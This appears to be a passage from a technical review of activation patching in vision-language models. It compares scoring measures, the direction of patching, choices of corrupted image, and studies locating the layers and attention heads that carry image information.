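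If both photos are intact, the same run counts as patching in both directions. Suppose we copy a state from a photo of a dog on the bed into a run on the suitcase photo. The patch restores information for the answer "dog" and inserts a corrupted state for the answer "suitcase". Salazar and colleagues patch this way and score the probability of the other photo's answer.

### Measuring how much a patch restores

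The restoration score is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability of "suitcase" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run, the score is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5.

The logit difference is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can report the change in this difference or divide that change by the gap between the two runs, as in the restoration score.

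Schaumlöffel and colleagues use perplexity instead. They feed the model the correct answer and compute the perplexity of its tokens. They leave out brackets and other fixed parts of a box's coordinates, which the model predicts almost perfectly in any run. Their mediation fraction is:

$$MF = \frac{P_{\text{corrupted}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{corrupted}} - P_{\text{clean}}}$$

For a one-token answer, perplexity is one divided by the token's probability. The same patch can therefore look very different under the three measures. The table uses the clean and corrupted probabilities above and assumes that "suitcase" and "pillow" are the only possible answers.

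| Probability after patching | Restoration score | Share of the logit difference restored | Mediation fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the model still gives "pillow" a probability of 80%, but the mediation fraction is above one half. Perplexity falls steeply when a very unlikely answer becomes slightly more likely, so the mediation fraction can be high even if the patch did not restore the answer.

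A measure that divides by the gap becomes unstable when the gap is small. Suppose the model says "yes, there is a suitcase" with a probability of 0.95 for the clean photo and 0.90 for the edited one, because it guesses from the scene. A patch that lowers the probability only slightly, to 0.88, then has a mediation fraction of about −0.4. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found many negative fractions, especially in InternVL, and attribute them to signals from the clean photo that conflict with the edited one. Some could instead come from small gaps, since their models often answered "yes" about objects that were no longer in the photo. They argue that such answers are not a problem because they compare each photo with its own edited version. This comparison cancels out what the two runs share, but it does not make the gap larger.

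Salazar and colleagues limit the problem by using only pairs of photos for which the model answers both questions correctly. They also set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. If a useless patch raises the probability as often as it lowers it, replacing its negative scores with 0 makes its average score positive. Dividing the average change by the average gap avoids both problems, because no pair with a small gap can dominate the result.

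Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. Adding 2 to a word's raw score, by contrast, can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But the logit difference can also mislead. In the example, the model strongly prefers "pillow" in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model until it has no preference among words moves the logit difference halfway to its clean value without restoring any information. The damage would show in the probability of "suitcase", which would be close to zero among thousands of possible words. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the scores of the individual answers and computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

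### Two routes to the same answer

The direction of patching matters most when information reaches the answer by more than one route. Suppose routes A and B both carry information from the photo in the clean run, and neither does in the corrupted run. In one toy model, either route alone is enough to name the suitcase. In another, the model must judge whether the suitcase and the pillow are the same color, and it needs both routes because A carries the suitcase's color and B carries the pillow's. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

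| Patch | Either route is enough | Both routes are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | +1 | 0 |
| Restore B in the corrupted run | +1 | 0 |
| Restore both | +1 | +1 |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupt B in the clean run | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupt both | −1 | −1 |

The total effect is 1 in both models. The separate effects of restoring A and B sum to 2 when either route is enough and to 0 when both are necessary, and for corrupting them the sums are reversed. Indirect effects therefore need not sum to the total effect, and a researcher who ranks components by only one direction can miss both routes completely. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two cases as OR and AND gates. (Their paragraph on the OR gate twice has "denoising" where it should have "noising".)

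Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the first case to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. Mueller recommends patching in both directions and counting a component as a cause if either direction shows an effect.

This rule works for both toy models but not for every combination of them. Suppose the answer requires information from a third route, C, as well as from either A or B. Restoring A alone does nothing because C is still missing, and corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works. The researcher would have to restore A and C together to find A's effect. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, so Mueller suggests searches that add one component at a time.

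Real components are rarely this redundant. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that parallel causes usually add to one another's effects. Backup components also tend to compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component's effect could still be detected.

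The two directions can still give very different results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the part of the total effect that the direct and indirect effects leave unexplained:

$$INT = TE - NDE - NIE$$

NDE and NIE here are the natural direct effect and natural indirect effect, as Pearl defines them. For each route, the interaction is −1 when either route alone is enough and +1 when both are necessary. Inserting a corrupted state measures the NIE plus this interaction, while restoring a clean state measures only the NIE.

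They patched every attention head of several text-only models in both directions and compared the two resulting rankings of the heads. One task, which Li and Janson also used, was to name the person who receives something. In GPT-2-small, the correlation between the rankings was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence only swapped the names, and 0.51 when it differed more. In GPT-2-medium, the correlation in the second case was only 0.15.

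Neither ranking was clearly better. Inserting gave backup heads scores that were too low, while restoring gave scores near zero to heads that work only when others are active. Unexpectedly, corrupting the 26 heads that researchers had identified as responsible for the task lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, more than the 3.68 drop from corrupting all 144 heads.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the interaction, which depends on how much the change in input alters the component, how much it alters the rest of the model, and how nonlinear the later layers are. They use this limit to explain Vig and colleagues' nearly additive results for attention heads, since changing "she" to "he" alters the internal states very little. Removing a suitcase from a photo changes many image tokens at once, so interactions in vision-language models may well be larger.

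Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured one interaction directly. They compared the effect of replacing a later head's output when an earlier head was in its clean state and when it was not:

$$\left[Y(A', B') - Y(A', B)\right] - \left[Y(A, B') - Y(A, B)\right]$$

$A$ and $B$ are the clean outputs of the earlier and later head, and primes mark replaced outputs. Patching one head at a time generally omits the two runs in the first bracket. For two connected heads in GPT-2-small, on the same name-completion task, the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads remains unresolved. It still suggests that interactions between particular components can be small, even in a task where the two directions of patching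 often give different results.

### The position of the patch

In models such as LLaVA-1.5, the clean and corrupted inputs differ only in their image tokens, which fixes some scores in advance:

| Hidden states restored | Before the first layer | After the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 1 | 0 |
| All query tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Last token | 0 | 1 |
| Whole sequence | 1 | 1 |

Only the layers in between are informative. Salazar and colleagues patch the image tokens, query tokens and last token separately at each layer. On the text-mediated pathway, the score for the query tokens should rise as the score for the image tokens falls, then fall as the score for the last token rises. On the direct pathway, the score for the last token should rise as the score for the image tokens falls, while the score for the query tokens stays low. Restoring the whole sequence gives a score of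 1 at every layer, because the restored activations are the only input to the later layers, so this patch cannot show where the information is carried.

A late hidden state can score high even if the model computed the answer earlier, because it contains the contributions of all earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, although the model also needs the head and both words.

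Patching the output of a single head isolates that head's contribution, but the result still depends on which token positions are patched. Schaumlöffel and colleagues patch each head at all prompt tokens at once, so a high mediation fraction identifies an important head but does not show whether the head passes information to the last token, to the query tokens or between image tokens.

### From a causal effect to an explanation

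An effect at each step of a pathway does not prove that information travels the whole way. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling toward them, and survives because they ducked. The boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, changing the photo may alter the query tokens' hidden states, and changing those hidden states may alter the answer. But the query tokens also hold the question, so their effect on the answer could come from the question alone. To test the text-mediated pathway, the researcher has to copy over the difference that the photo makes to the query tokens' hidden states while keeping the question the same.

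Patching also detects only components whose outputs depend on the difference between the two inputs. If both photos come with the question "What is on the bed?", a head that makes the model answer with a noun has about the same output in both runs. Patching that head changes little, even if the model could not answer without it.

Even when patching finds an effect, it may not establish the component's role. A head that restores "suitcase" might carry the object's identity, or only its location, which later heads use to find it. It might also lower the score of "pillow". A researcher could separate the first two possibilities by using two photos that show the same suitcase in different places, and then two that show different objects in the same place. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend path patching, in which the copied state reaches only one chosen later component. This can show whether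 a head affects the answer directly or through another head.

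## How the choice of corrupted image changes the result

Activation patching detects only components whose outputs differ between the clean and corrupted runs, so its result depends on how the corrupted image differs from the clean one. Researchers have used noise, blank images, other photos and edited versions of the same photo. In BLIP, patching identified different layers with two of these choices.

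### Noise on BLIP's image vectors

Palit and colleagues wanted to know in which layers BLIP uses visual information. They tested 200 color questions from COCO-QA, a set of questions about everyday photos with one-word answers. They chose colors because BLIP answered 80% of these questions correctly, compared with 26% for locations and 3% for counting. (BLIP tends to write numbers as digits, while COCO-QA expects words.)

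BLIP's image encoder turns each photo into 577 vectors. Palit and colleagues multiplied all 577 by a single random factor, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. They then restored one hidden state at a time in the question encoder or the answer decoder, which have 12 layers each. Only the last layer of the question encoder had a large effect on the answer, while the effect in the answer decoder was concentrated in the last three layers.

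They left two explanations open. BLIP may process vision and language separately until the final layers, or the final layers may override the earlier ones, which could still have a weak effect of their own. BLIP's design makes the second explanation quite plausible. The question encoder attends to the image in every layer, so after a patch in an early layer, the later layers keep adding information from the noisy image, whereas no further noise can enter after a patch in the last layer.

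The strength of the noise also matters. Palit and colleagues tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30. The average restoration score fell as the noise grew, and was negative at a few levels. They chose 5 so that restoration would be neither trivial nor impossible. At that setting, the noise factor makes the image vectors about five times as long (as a root mean square), far from the vectors BLIP was trained on. If the factor is a single number for the whole photo, as one of their formulas suggests, the corrupted vectors still contain the information about the photo's colors, and BLIP fails only because of their size or reversed sign.

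### Natural photos instead of noise

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) replaces the noise with a second photo that differs in one labeled concept. For example, a puppy lying on grass becomes a goat lying on grass. The question offers both answers, and the model has to pick the right one. The image pairs come from three collections. One varies the subject, action or object of a scene, another varies the state of an object (such as a modern or ancient building), and the third varies the emotion on a face.

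One study patched the feed-forward and attention modules of BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 separately. With natural image pairs, the feed-forward modules in the early and middle layers had clear effects. With noise, only the last layer had a clear effect. The questions and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the corruption.

Photos of a puppy and a goat usually differ in more than the animal, so the early and middle layers could be responding to the background. Golovanevsky and colleagues also created pairs by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint part of the original photo, for instance to put a man on a chair instead of on sand. The results closely resembled those for natural pairs. Since the repainted photos keep much of the original scene, background differences are probably not the main reason for the effect in the earlier layers.

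Golovanevsky and colleagues also argue that their result is more credible because studies of text-only models found the middle layers important. This argument is weaker, because one of the best-known of those studies itself used noise, and its middle-layer peak largely disappears with a different corruption. Their sample is also selective. They patched only questions that BLIP had answered correctly, and BLIP gave the exact expected wording for only 16% of the questions about scenes, although each question named both options.

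### How noise disturbs a model

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a text prompt: adding noise to the vectors of its key words, and swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of facts, noise produced a clear middle-layer peak in the effect of patching GPT-2 XL's feed-forward modules, around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was only a fifth to a half as high.

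Zhang and Nanda then studied the attention heads that GPT-2-small uses to copy the correct name to the end of sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On intact sentences, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads worked as before but copied "John". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

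Zhang and Nanda see this split as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism, but an undamaged model might well do the same, because the sentence no longer shows who gave the book once the second name is unreadable. In their next, more convincing experiment, they restored the outputs of the earlier heads that steer the copying heads toward the right name. This recovered the whole logit difference with swapped names (a score of 1.04) but only about half with noise (0.49), so the noise must also have affected the answer by other routes. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

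The problem is worse for images because researchers have to corrupt far more tokens. In a text prompt, the noise usually covers a name of fewer than five tokens, and restoring one of them can repair much of the damage. In LLaVA-1.5, restoring one image token leaves 575 noisy ones, which all later tokens can still attend to. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added noise to all 576 image tokens in LLaVA or all 729 in a multimodal version of Phi-2, as well as to the words that refer to the image. No patch usefully recovered the answer, even when they restored ten layers at a time.

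The number of tokens cannot fully explain the difference, because a goat photo also changes every image vector, and the later layers keep reading from those vectors after a patch. The difference is probably that the goat photo's vectors have a normal size and form, so a restored state can still compete with the evidence they contribute for the wrong animal.

### Changing the question instead of the image

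Basu and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the image unchanged. They studied factual questions such as "Which city is this building located in?", paired with a photo of the Space Needle in Seattle. They call the words "this building" the visual constraint, because they refer to something in the image that the answer has to match. In the corrupted run, they replaced these words with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needed the photo. They then restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention modules from the original run and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

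This pair keeps every hidden state within the range that ordinary questions produce, at least before patching. But the experiment cannot show where in the image tokens the model represents the Space Needle. Those tokens come before the question, so the causal mask gives them identical hidden states in both runs, and patching them has no effect.

Changing the words "this building" between runs can show where the model combines them with information from the photo. But the two runs then contain different words at that position, and module outputs in the first layers depend heavily on the word itself. Restoring those outputs may partly undo the change of wording instead of supplying visual information, which could contribute to the strong effects that Basu and colleagues found in early layers. A useful control would be to keep "this building" in both runs and swap the photo for one of another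 landmark.

### What each kind of image pair holds constant

Every corrupted image keeps some properties of the clean image, and patching cannot trace those properties. The table lists the main types of corruption and, for each, other possible causes of a measured effect.

| Corrupted image | What stays the same | Possible confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Only the question | Unusual internal states; dependence on noise strength |
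| Blank image | Only the question | Loss of the whole scene; guessing from the question |
| Another natural photo | The labeled concepts, except one | Background, lighting, and the object's size and position |
| Mirror image | Objects, colors and sizes | Reversed writing; new content in almost every image token |
| Photo with the object removed | Most of the background | Traces of the editing; guessing from the scene |
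| Photo with one property edited | Most of the image outside the edited region | Failed edits; visible artifacts |

A blank image is easy to make, but every component that responds to any feature of the scene may then show an effect. The difference between the two runs can also be small if the model can guess the answer from the question, as Gupta and colleagues' results with gray images suggest. Removing an object leaves the rest of the scene intact but makes the answer easier to guess, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that their models' answers often still included the removed object.

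Mirror images suit questions about left and right because they reverse the answer but keep the same objects. They work well for patching query tokens or the last token, but patching only some of the image tokens is riskier. If a suitcase lies to the left of a pillow, the mirror image has the pillow on the left. Restoring the left half of the original then produces an image with two suitcases and no pillow.

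With natural pairs, background differences should partly average out over many photos, because they don't consistently favor one answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues add that image encoders recognize objects despite small changes in context. But a component's output can change with the background even if the model still recognizes the object. Larger differences between the runs also allow larger interactions between components, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in text-only models.

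### Editing one property of a photo

Wang, Hu and Jiang (*V-SEAM*, 2025) tried to make image pairs that come closer to differing in only one property. They started from yes/no questions about photos in GQA, such as "Is the shirt blue?". GPT-4o rewrote each question with a different property, for example "Is the shirt black?". A segmentation model then outlined the shirt, and the image editor PowerPaint changed that region to match the new question. They could also change objects ("Is there a dog in this picture?") and relations ("Is the person riding the horse?") this way.

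They checked the edited photos by hand and discarded about 10%, because the editor had changed something outside the region or had not made the intended change. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly for the original photo and differently for the edited one, so that there was always a change in the answer to explain by patching. This excludes photos in which the model ignored the edit, perhaps because it relied on the background, so the results may overstate how much models generally use the edited region.

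Wang and colleagues checked how much each corruption changes a photo by computing the cosine similarity between the image encoder's overall vectors for the original and altered versions. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Corruption | Color questions | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Redrawing the whole photo | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
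| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Weak noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Strong noise | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The local edits change the overall vector least, but weak noise changes it only slightly more. The similarity score measures only how close the altered photo is to the original, not whether the model represents it like a normal photo. A photo with an odd smear on the shirt could score higher than an ordinary photo of another room. Comparing the edited photos with a large set of real ones would be more informative.

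### Present or absent, suitcase or dog

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to illustrate why the choice of prompt pair matters. Translating the prompt into Italian traces where a model represents the language. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces how the model identifies the landmark and recalls its location. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces how the model selects which fact about the landmark to give.

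The same applies to the photo of a suitcase on a bed. Suppose a model has three heads that respond to different things. The researcher asks the model "What is on the bed?" and compares this photo with one of an empty bed or one with a dog in the suitcase's place, using the same question for each photo.

| The head responds to | Suitcase vs. empty bed | Suitcase vs. dog |
|---|---|---|
| Any object on the bed | Output differs | Output is the same |
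| Suitcases | Output differs | Output differs |
| Dogs | Output is the same | Output differs |

Patching with the empty bed can reveal the first two heads but never the third, while patching with the dog can reveal the last two but never the first. A study that used the empty bed might therefore report that the general object head carries information about the suitcase, while a study that used the dog would find no effect of that head. Both results would be correct for their own image pair, but neither would establish that all the heads involved in naming the suitcase had been found.

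The choice of image pair also affects how to score the answer. When the corrupted photo shows a dog, the logit difference between "suitcase" and "dog" is a natural measure. An empty bed has no equally obvious wrong answer, since the model might say "pillow", "blanket" or "nothing". Noise has the same drawback, so Zhang and Nanda used the alternative answer from the swapped prompts to compare the two methods.

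Their experiments on names show how much these choices can matter. Patching detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the recipient's name when they changed only the second mention of the giver, but almost every version of the method detected all three when they changed the first mentions of both names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences to explore what each component does, and a wide range of differences to confirm that a set of components is complete.

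### States outside the model's normal range

Combining states from a model's runs on two normal photos can produce an abnormal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain this with states that fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle, $r\sqrt{2}$ from its center. They also tested three common ways of altering states in real networks, and all three moved the states away from their usual distribution.

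Copying a whole hidden state avoids this problem at the patched position, because the state occurred in a normal run. But later layers combine it with states from a different photo, and may compute something unusual as a result. Copying a single head's output mixes the two runs immediately, because the layer adds that output to contributions from the other run.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the later layers ignore it, although this depends on what the researcher wants to claim. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of that kind but can influence the answer. In one of their examples, a small network has a unit that computes

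$$u = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The unit $u$ is zero for all four normal inputs. Adding the average difference between the two classes to the class-B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. This raises $u$ to 0.5, and the network switches to class A through this unit alone. A researcher who saw only the answer would wrongly conclude that the patch had used the normal route. For the other class-B input, the same change works through a unit that is also active on normal inputs, so a single type of patch can succeed for different reasons.

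The risk is greater when researchers patch only one direction within a hidden state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction $v = (v_0 + v_1)/\sqrt{2}$ made of two perpendicular parts. The first, $v_0$, differs between inputs $A$ and $B$ but has no effect on the output, so $Wv_0 = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$. The second, $v_1$, could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs. Copying the value along $v$ from $A$ to $B$ changes the output by:

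$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_A - a_B)\cdot v_0\right] W v_1$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two states. The patch turns a difference the model ignores into a change along a direction the model does not normally use for this distinction. This can change the answer even though neither the difference nor the direction carries the information in an ordinary run.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a patched state's distance from normal states shows if the patch worked through a hidden pathway. They added such pathways to four text-only models. The pathways were inactive on all test prompts, and switching them off revealed which patches depended on them. Two common distance measures could not reliably identify the successful patches that relied on a hidden pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, both measures did worse than chance in every model.

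Liu and Chen had more success with the later layers. They limited each neuron in those layers to the values it takes in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches appeared to depend on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but only with a method that searched for a direction to patch while avoiding those the model normally uses.

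Patching between two natural inputs therefore seems much safer than an optimized search, at least in text-only models. But patching in a vision-language model can replace hundreds of states at once, so it still needs a control for the mismatch between the two runs. One could copy the same hidden states from a different photo that also shows a suitcase on a bed. If the model then stops answering "suitcase", the mismatch alone can change the answer, and a similar effect from the dog photo would be weak evidence that the patched states carry the object's identity.

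## Which layers and attention heads carry the effect

Researchers can use activation patching to test a whole layer or a single attention head. They patch layers to find roughly when a model uses image information, and patch heads to try to identify the components responsible. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model has 32 layers but 1,024 heads, so ranking its heads reliably is much harder than ranking its layers.

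### Early layers in factual questions

When Basu and colleagues patched questions about "this building", the feed-forward modules in layers 1–4 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA had the largest effects. In LLaVA's underlying text-only language model, with questions that name the landmark, layers 4–7 had the largest effects. Basu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models do.

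The gap is small, and the two results are not fully comparable. Restoring one layer at a time produced a visible effect in LLaVA, but the text-only model needed a window of five, which makes its layer range less precise. The questions are also worded differently. A model given the words "Space Needle" has to combine them before it can identify the landmark, which may take a few layers whether or not the model can process images. Tracing the text-only questions in LLaVA would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

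When a question added a condition in words, such as "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006", Basu and colleagues had to restore at least six layers at a time, and the effects extended into the middle layers. To study the next step, from the words "this building" to the last token, they combined attention weights with value vectors instead of patching. Layers 16 and 17 contributed most. The size of this contribution predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.63 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.76 for the model's confidence.

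### When color information leaves the image tokens

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues used recolored photos, such as one of a blue banana, from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025). The visible color in these photos conflicts with the usual color the model knows from training. At each layer, they decoded the last token's hidden state into words and looked for the crossover, the point where the visible color's score rises above the usual color's and stays there. In the seven smaller models they studied, the average crossover came between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers.

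They then patched nine models on 100 photos each. They copied hidden states from a run on a yellow banana into the run on the blue one, at a layer shortly before the crossover, and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". The table lists the models by crossover depth. The last column is the number of flips from patching the image tokens divided by the number from patching all tokens.

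| Model | Crossover depth | Flips, all tokens | Flips, image tokens | Flips, text tokens | Effect kept by image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82 | 83 | 0 | 101% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40% | 60 | 58 | 0 | 97% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 | 100% |
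| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 | 99% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 | 70% |

Patching only the last token flipped 0–1% of answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching, a standard method for text-only models, does not work for vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens. But the last token's final hidden state determines the answer, so patching it in a late enough layer must change the answer. The result shows only that the last token can still get color information from the image tokens after the patched layer.

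Replacing the whole sequence reproduces the other run at any depth, so the figures for all tokens provide little information about the chosen layer. The flips fall short of 100 because some models had already answered "yellow" for the blue banana, or gave another answer after the patch. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that redundancy across layers may also contribute, but a patch of the whole sequence leaves no other source of information. They also stress that no answer changed from "yellow" to "blue" in 900 runs, which is expected because the patched states came from a photo of a yellow banana.

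In seven of the nine models, patching the image tokens alone flipped almost as many answers as patching everything, so at that depth the later layers were still getting the color from the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it produced only 70% of the effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that this model's architecture moves some visual information into the text tokens, and note that the gap disappears in the larger version of the model.

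The table suggests that patch depth is a simpler explanation. Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B have the latest crossovers, so the researchers patched them at the greatest relative depth, where more color information had probably left the image tokens. They patched the larger versions of both models earlier because their crossovers come earlier. Patching every model at several depths would show whether architecture or size also matters.

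Text tokens may still hold color information despite their 0–2% result. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the text tokens flipped no answers and patching the image tokens flipped 57, but patching both flipped 82. For about 25 photos, the model changed its answer only when both groups were patched. Its text tokens evidently held some color information by then, but not enough to outweigh the image tokens.

### Heads that respond to a change in the image

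Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for attention heads that matter across three tasks involving scenes, object states and facial expressions. They changed either the photo or the answer options in the question, and patched one head at a time. They call a head "universal" if its effect on the logit difference was consistently two standard deviations above the average.

BLIP has three such heads among those that connect text to the image. LLaVA-1.5 has seven that matter both when the photo changes and when the text changes, though the paper's text and table list different heads for one of the seven. Another twelve matter only when the photo changes, all in layers 14–20 (counting from zero), and two matter only when the text changes.

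Golovanevsky and colleagues looked at the heads' attention maps to find out what the heads do. In BLIP, one head attends to the object that a word refers to (object detection). Another attends away from the object (object suppression). The last spreads its attention more evenly, away from a few uninformative patches that attract very high attention on average (outlier suppression). In LLaVA, all seven heads that matter for both kinds of change show outlier suppression. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's heads, unlike LLaVA's, link words to parts of the image.

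The evidence for this contrast is weak, because for LLaVA they describe the maps of only those seven heads. Object detection is more likely to be found in the twelve heads that respond only to changes in the photo. BLIP gives another reason for caution, because its outlier suppression head supposedly filters visual information but had no significant effect when the photo changed. In all three tasks, the model also has to choose between two options named in the question, so a head that copies the chosen option into the answer would seem universal even if it played no role in an open question.

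*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured the attention of 20 heads in Gemma 3 that favor the image when it contradicts common knowledge, and averaged their attention for each of 20 photos. In the median photo, the contradictory object received 4.4 times as much attention per token as the background, compared with 0.9 times for random heads. This makes it more plausible that the heads read from the object. An experiment could confirm this by blocking the heads from the object's tokens and comparing the effect with blocking the same number of background tokens.

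### Separate heads for naming and locating

Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched individual attention heads using 50 pairs of photos, each pair showing a scene with an object and the same scene with the object removed. They asked the models either to say whether the object was present or to give a bounding box for it. The heads with the highest mediation fractions were mostly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL-3.5. Outside these ranges, nearly all heads scored close to zero.

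These layers start somewhat earlier than the photo heads that Golovanevsky and colleagues found in the same LLaVA model, which may be because they patched the word "Assistant" near the end of the prompt. Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched all prompt tokens, so they could also detect heads that pass information to earlier text tokens or between image tokens.

The two tasks shared two of their ten strongest heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Of their top 50 heads, they shared 20 in the smaller LLaVA model, 15 in the larger one and 18 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the tasks depend on largely distinct heads.

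The two tasks share 20 of their 50 important heads in the smaller LLaVA, whereas two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about two or three. But the important heads for both tasks are mostly in the same six layers, which contain 192 heads, and two random sets of 50 from those layers would share about 13. The overlap is therefore only somewhat larger than the shared layers would predict.

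The two lists could differ partly because one task requires a single "yes" and the other a series of coordinates. Heads that help write numbers could therefore rank highly for localization without carrying the object's position. Measurement noise would also make the lists differ, even if both tasks used the same heads.

### Negative mediation fractions

A negative mediation fraction means that copying a head's output from the photo with the object lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the two photos conflict or because some of these heads carry evidence against the answer.

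A head can indeed oppose the correct answer in an ordinary run, for example by supporting a different object in the scene. But the score can also be negative for reasons that have little to do with the head's role. Perplexity has a minimum of 1 but no maximum, so a patch can lose far more than it can gain. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.90 with the original photo and 0.10 with the edited one. The highest possible mediation fraction is then 1.01. If a patch lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.05, the fraction is:

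$$MF = \frac{10 - 20}{10 - 1.11} \approx -1.1$$

A drop of five percentage points in one pair of photos cancels out a complete restoration in another. A few such drops could make a head's average negative even if the head usually helps.

The sign can also reverse if removing the object makes the model slightly more confident that it is present. If the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.92, for example, the denominator is negative. A patch that raises the probability to 0.95 then scores about −1.4, although it made the correct answer more likely.

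Patching in the other direction would help separate these explanations. If a head really lowers the probability of the correct answer, replacing its output in the run on the original photo should raise that probability. If the negative score came from combining states from two different photos, the replacement would be more likely to lower it in this direction too.

### Heads that work together

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found that testing heads one at a time can miss most of their contribution. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photo, using 200 COCO photos for which each model had given the correct answer. To cut a head off from the image, they replaced the keys and values of its image tokens with averages. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted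 for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score.

They therefore cut off many different combinations of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top\theta + b$$

Each entry of $x$ is 1 if a head can attend to the image and 0 if it can't. $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted score of the right answer, and each coefficient in $\theta$ estimates one head's contribution. The score is 0 when all heads are cut off from the image and 1 when none are. The model explained at least 77% of the variance on average, so most of the effect could be treated as a sum of the heads' separate contributions.

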